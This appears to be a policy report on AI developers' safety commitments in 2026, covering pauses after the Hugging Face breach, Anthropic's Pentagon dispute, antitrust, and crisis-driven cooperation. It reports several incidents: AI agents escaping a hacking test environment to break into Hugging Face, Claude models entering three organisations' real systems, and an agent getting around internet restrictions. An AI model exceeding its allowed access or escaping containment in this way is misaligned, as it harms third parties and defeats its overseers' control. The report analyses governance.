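Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI announced it. The update that introduced the clause also made testing for disinformation risk voluntary. A post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

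A developer may not need an escape clause if its ordinary rules are unclear. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as its first with High cybersecurity risk. Safety experts said that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required protections against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could (Fortune, 2026). That July, OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrower reading of the rule.

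OpenAI has since announced a more thorough revision. In May 2026 it published a separate document on how it meets new laws in California and the EU, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI (2026)). By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). How the rewrite treats the competitor clause will be important. OpenAI could strengthen the clause by asking an independent evaluator to decide whether its conditions are met.

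The new laws make it harder for a large developer to have no published safety framework, but they do less to stop it from weakening a voluntary one. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so either company can remove a voluntary promise without changing the text it shows to regulators.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Anthropic argued in February that a developer that stopped alone might make the world less safe. That summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work without any promise from competitors to do the same.

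In early August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments.

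On 18 August OpenAI said it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. Many research projects on Astra and cybersecurity remained paused until they could meet a tougher standard (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

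OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra*, says the largest run resumed on 28 August, and the company began releasing Astra on 3 September.

Some of the slowdown lasted longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that a new monitoring system, mandatory for the most capable training runs, needs about 20% more computing power, so a run that would have taken 100 days might take about 120 on the same chips. If OpenAI kept accepting this slowdown while competitors did not, that would be better evidence of durability than a two-week stop.

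Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The promises about competitors in its policy don't seem to have required these steps. Anthropic used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April.

In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company said it did so despite losing ground to competitors. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer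 model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

#### Old promises or new decisions

The Astra restrictions have the clearest link to an earlier promise. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to assess the model's cyber abilities and strengthen its safeguards before release if the risk was too high. The company acted on a preliminary finding, as it had with biology in 2025. But the framework did not specify much about how to respond to Critical capabilities, so OpenAI had to decide much of the detail in August.

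The later stops look more like new decisions. OpenAI said its August measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not only a response to the breach. The September pause followed a specific failure, and the company chose its scope at the time.

These episodes weaken the claim that a developer in a close race cannot pause without falling behind. OpenAI paused more than once in two months and still released a leading model in September. The episodes are weaker evidence that a company would keep a promise against its own interests. After its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI faced close public scrutiny and possible legal trouble, and a second attack would probably have harmed it far more than losing a few weeks of training. The harder test is whether a company would pause over a bad internal result when customers have noticed nothing and a competitor is about to release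 a stronger model.

### Proposals to slow down together

In an essay on 12 September titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps toward a more coordinated approach: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

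Embedded evaluators could make a later mutual promise easier to check. An evaluator who visits for a week before a release sees the tests the company has prepared, while one who works there all year could notice skipped tests or a large training run that began early. But the pledge would mean little if the company could end an evaluator's contract after an embarrassing report or block publication of the findings.

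Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can deal with a dangerous model when it finds one. The delay shows that Meta is sometimes willing to wait, but it does not assure competitors that Meta will do the same with its next model, so they still have a reason to hurry.

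According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI later proposed that leading developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. That would prevent careful companies from losing business to careless ones. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor a system's behaviour well enough.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next word, or part of a word, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and OpenAI has published data on how its own models' perplexity has changed.

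Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a threshold for danger. Companies would have to measure it on the same text, divided into words in the same way, or correct for the difference. More importantly, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI accepts that developers could combine perplexity with other tests, and that a measure of intelligence does not guarantee control. It also says it would rather not build superintelligence than lose control, but this is a declaration of principle, since it doesn't specify which result would make the company stop.

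#### Competition law

Companies that agreed on shared thresholds would face the same antitrust risk as the Accord's signatories. A pact to delay products would be an even more obvious target than common safety standards. Such agreements are hard to defend on safety grounds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings.

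The antitrust risk of a promise depends on its form. A unilateral promise carries the least risk, because a company can decide to test its own models for longer, or to admit an evaluator, without agreeing anything with a competitor. An explicit mutual promise to slow down carries the most. A conditional promise falls in between, because a public offer to wait if others wait could look like an invitation to collude. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing only safety information and setting their own release dates, but this would defeat much of the purpose of a mutual promise. A law that imposed the same thresholds on every company would avoid most of the problem, as would a specific exemption from Congress.

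### When the government wants fewer limits

While Anthropic was rewriting its scaling policy, it was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over military uses of its Claude models. The company had restricted their use in autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until later that week to accept revised terms. If it refused, it could lose its contracts or be designated a "supply chain risk", which could restrict its role in defence programmes. The government might also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to fill orders for national defence.

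The two events are easy to confuse because they happened in the same week. Anthropic's scaling policy deals with catastrophic risks from its models, while the military limits were part of its terms of use, so changing the scaling policy did not give the department what it wanted.

The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It had a reasonable argument that elected officials, legislators and courts, not a supplier, should set the limits on military force. Commanders also need to know that they won't lose access to software during an operation because its maker objects. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the mass surveillance that AI makes possible. A supplier that knows its product's defects has good reason to restrict dangerous uses, though this supports the limit on weapons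 better than the limit on surveillance.

Anthropic refused the terms, and the department applied the label. The company sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Both rulings were interim and did not settle how far the government may go in penalising a company for its terms of use.

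Anthropic kept a specific limit after the government had made doing so expensive, which is better evidence of durability than most company promises provide. It could bear the cost because it earned most of its money elsewhere, and some customers and employees probably valued its refusal. A developer that relied mainly on defence contracts would have found the same promise much harder to keep.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum extended the pressure to other developers by putting their contracts at risk if they repeatedly limit government use. It does not prohibit such limits, and a later president could withdraw it. But while it remains in force, a company that expects to sell to the government has a reason to leave strict limits out of its terms from the start, and outsiders may never learn that the company considered them.

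Competition makes this pressure more effective. City AM notes that some of Anthropic's rivals had signed broader agreements with the Pentagon, so the department could buy a similar model from someone else. Even if Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of a weapon, the weapon could still use another company's AI. The limits would have more effect if all the leading developers adopted them, but a joint refusal to supply the government could lead to an antitrust case and a harsher official response.

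A government can also demand more caution than a company wants, as the administration did that month when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. A similar order could shut out the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. The companies could reduce that risk by choosing American evaluators with security clearances, but foreign governments would then have less reason to trust the findings.

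## Whether a crisis produces lasting cooperation

OpenAI tightened its safety rules only after its agents broke into another company. Some researchers similarly expect governments to accept demanding limits on AI only after a disaster has made inaction worse for them than cooperation.

### Why a disaster might break the deadlock

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, argues that a crisis could make binding rules easier to agree. In its account, rivalry, weak institutions and companies' control of information now block such rules. A visible shock, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets, would give leaders less time to decide and weaken those who can normally veto an agreement. The paper does not present such a crisis as desirable, and calls preparing for one "explicitly second-best".

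Its best historical case is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which hit all the major economies at once. Officials understood how the panic was spreading, and central banks already had the power to act. Governments later replaced an existing forum with the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules for how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in either.

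The other two cases are less encouraging. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no international body had the authority to act. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying which targets are off limits, although the UN norms they cite date from 2015. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement that followed contains no binding guidance on sharing vaccines fairly.

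Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers equally, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. Many plausible AI crises would fail at least one of these conditions. A cyberattack by an AI agent, for example, might damage one country and leave its rival stronger.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

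Leicht reaches a similar conclusion from naval history in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. The United States, Britain and Japan kept building battleships after the First World War, although all would have saved money by stopping together. In his account, they stopped when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

Governments that negotiate AI rules in advance may also change their view of AI during the talks. Officials might reach a compromise on deepfakes, and their leaders might then decide that the real issue is weapons. Leicht says something like this nearly sank the EU's AI Act. He recommends that experts prepare narrow proposals that leaders could adopt in parts at a late-night crisis meeting.

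The treaty's origins support his point about incentives. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, President Harding called the 1921 conference largely for domestic political advantage, after a senator from his own party had tried to cut naval spending and the public had rallied to disarmament. Voters in Britain, France and Italy also objected to high military spending, according to the U.S. Navy's history. But the war had been over for three years and no sudden disaster preceded the conference. The immediate pressures came from budgets and voters.

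The treaty's commitments were deep. It required the United States, the British Empire and Japan to dispose of all battleships and battlecruisers, "built or building", that were not on an agreed list (FCDO, 1924). Together they gave up 70 existing or planned ships. The treaty fixed the three fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3, and Japan accepted the smallest in return for limits on new fortifications in the Pacific.

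The treaty took effect in August 1923. Its limits on battleships largely held for over a decade, despite the violations that Downs and colleagues describe. Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A conference in 1927 failed to close this gap. A second conference closed it in 1930, partly because governments wanted to save money after the stock-market crash of 1929.

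The depression that followed the crash later helped to end the Washington treaty. By the mid-1930s, governments had found that spending on warships could revive their economies. Japan's prime minister had forced the 1930 agreement past his admirals, but a gunman shot him soon afterwards, and the admirals who opposed naval limits gradually took control of the navy. They wanted a fleet as large as the American one. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* states that Japan considered it "inadmissible" to let the treaty continue.

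Japan was using a right that the treaty gave it. According to the text in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, the treaty would stay in force until the end of 1936 and then for as long as no power gave two years' notice. Notice from any one power would end it for all of them. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) regretted Japan's decision but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty.

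The treaty lasted just over 13 years and ended on the first date its terms allowed. Its open-ended design, which New START lacked, did not prevent this. An agreement made possible by a change in incentives can end when those incentives reverse.

### Four things that have to go right

The crisis argument depends on four premises:

- A crisis makes cooperation more attractive to the governments that matter.
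- Their leaders draw the same lesson from it.
- They use the plans that experts have prepared.
- The resulting commitments outlast public attention.

If each of the four premises had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24% (0.7⁴). The 70% is an illustration, but someone who finds every step likely should still doubt the conclusion.

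A crisis may intensify rivalry instead of reducing it. After an AI-driven attack on its power grid, a government might decide it needs stronger AI of its own. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had both effects. It helped produce the American–Soviet hotline and the test ban of 1963, but the Soviet Union also greatly expanded its missile forces in the following years. An accident that hurt both sides would give them less reason to race than an attack by one on the other.

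Leaders also tend to interpret a crisis in ways that fit what they already believe. Each can blame a rival, a company or a lack of regulation, and the best evidence may be in a developer's private records. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments investigate jointly and publish a shared account of the cause. This could work between allies, but the United States and China would have to show each other intelligence that both prefer to keep secret.

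Wilkinson and colleagues argue that prepared plans are useful, citing a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, that was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. This shows that a draft can be kept until it has political support, but no sudden crisis preceded Kigali, so it is weak evidence of what leaders do in an emergency. Leicht cites as a warning the Versailles peace talks of 1919, where politicians who wanted to punish Germany sidelined their experts. A plan that conflicts with public anger may likewise go unused.

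The last premise has problems even in finance. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act put US banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, was exempt from many of the stricter rules when it failed in March 2023. Leicht's preferred model for AI, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, did not last as long. The United States left it in 2018 after a change of president, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

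Wilkinson and colleagues can reply that the Financial Stability Board and the G20 still coordinate financial policy almost 20 years later. Both do ongoing work that benefits their members. A crisis may therefore have its most lasting effect when governments use it to create or strengthen an institution that stays useful between crises. However, members can still weaken particular rules while the institution survives, as the American banking law shows.

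### What happened after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier.

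Other developers had similar failures. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that misconfigured tests let Anthropic's models into the real systems of three organisations in incidents dating back to April. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

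These incidents did far less damage than the crises Wilkinson and colleagues studied, so they are only a partial test. If no lasting cooperation follows, supporters of the crisis argument can say that the shock was too small. That reply would be more convincing if they specified now how much harm, and to which countries, would be enough.

| Date in 2026 | Commitment | Parties | Deadline | Means of checking |
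|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Admit outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None reported | The evaluators themselves |
| 21 September | Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission | None | None |
| 26 September | AI incident channel | United States and China | None published | None |
| 29 September | White House Accord | President Trump and six companies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, agreed later | Auditors whom the companies choose |
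| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents | Three US agencies; developers may follow them | None | None required |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Six governments, ten companies and four other groups | None | Shared evaluation framework, not yet built |

The October practices respond most directly to the break-ins. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to restrict what agents can reach, monitor them, shut down unwanted activity and notify the government and affected parties. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An agent that found a gap in its test network and entered a stranger's server would qualify, but not if it did so because a hacker had hidden instructions in its input, according to the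 National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

The practices are voluntary, and a company's own leaders decide when work can safely resume. Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. A victim may indeed learn nothing if the developer chooses not to tell it.

#### How the premises fared

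The incidents did change some companies' behaviour. OpenAI, for example, decided to pause part of its training. *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for international safeguards.

Governments drew different lessons at the same meeting. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global safety standards. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said that worries about control were no reason for a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador warned against exclusive groups of countries and promoted open-source models, which are harder to restrict after release. The meeting is evidence against the premise that leaders learn the same lesson from a shock, at least one of this size.

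Plans prepared in advance did better within one country. The three American agencies based their October practices on an existing cybersecurity framework and incident guide, which probably helped them publish within about three months of the attack on Hugging Face. This fits Wilkinson and colleagues' view that governments respond to a crisis mainly with the tools they already have. Governments did not adopt the more demanding plans available, such as the draft treaty on superintelligence.

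#### Quick agreements and lasting ones

The Call for Control came about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and the Accord about eleven. This speed is weak evidence that the cooperation will last. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted conventions on early warning and assistance in only five months, and both are still in force. But those conventions mainly oblige countries to report accidents and cooperate on assistance, which is much less than a limit on training AI would demand. Governments and companies may also have moved quickly in 2026 because they agreed to little, since most items in the table have no deadline.

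A lasting change and a brief reaction would look much the same after a few months, so observers cannot yet tell them apart. Suppose that in a brief reaction, each commitment has a 50% chance of collapsing within a year, at a constant rate. Each would then have an 84% chance (0.5^0.25) of surviving its first three months. If six commitments failed independently, all six would still be intact about 35% of the time. If all six would certainly survive this long under a lasting change, someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should put the chance of a lasting change at 74% after seeing all six intact.

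That is too generous, because the six are not really independent. If they all held or collapsed together, the chance of a lasting change would rise only from 50% to 54%. Even 54% assumes that collapse is as likely in the first months as later, but few leaders abandon a promise while the public is still watching. The Accord's first deadline is also 31 December, so its signatories had no dated milestone to miss for most of the autumn.

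Two less prominent decisions may better indicate whether cooperation will last. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they exchange information about threats, was due to expire in December 2026. CNA reports that the president's task force was still working in November on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Renewing the law and finishing the standards would require effort after news coverage had declined. Miliband has promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and other governments can see whether he still does so if no new incident occurs.

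#### Whether the incidents caused the commitments

Some of this activity began before the attack on Hugging Face. President Trump signed the order on early access to models in June, and G7 leaders discussed the risks of frontier AI that month. In August OpenAI warned that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, which could have alarmed governments even if no agent had escaped. US politicians facing the November elections also had reasons to appear active.

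The evidence that the incidents led to a commitment is stronger for some commitments than for others. The Call for Control cites recent break-ins, and the October practices deal with the same kind of event. The evidence for the US-China channel is mostly its timing. Timing alone is weak evidence, because the United States also tightened its controls on chips for China four months after the attack, and few people would attribute that to the escaped agents. Drafts from before July, or records of who proposed each clause and when, would be better evidence of what the incidents changed.
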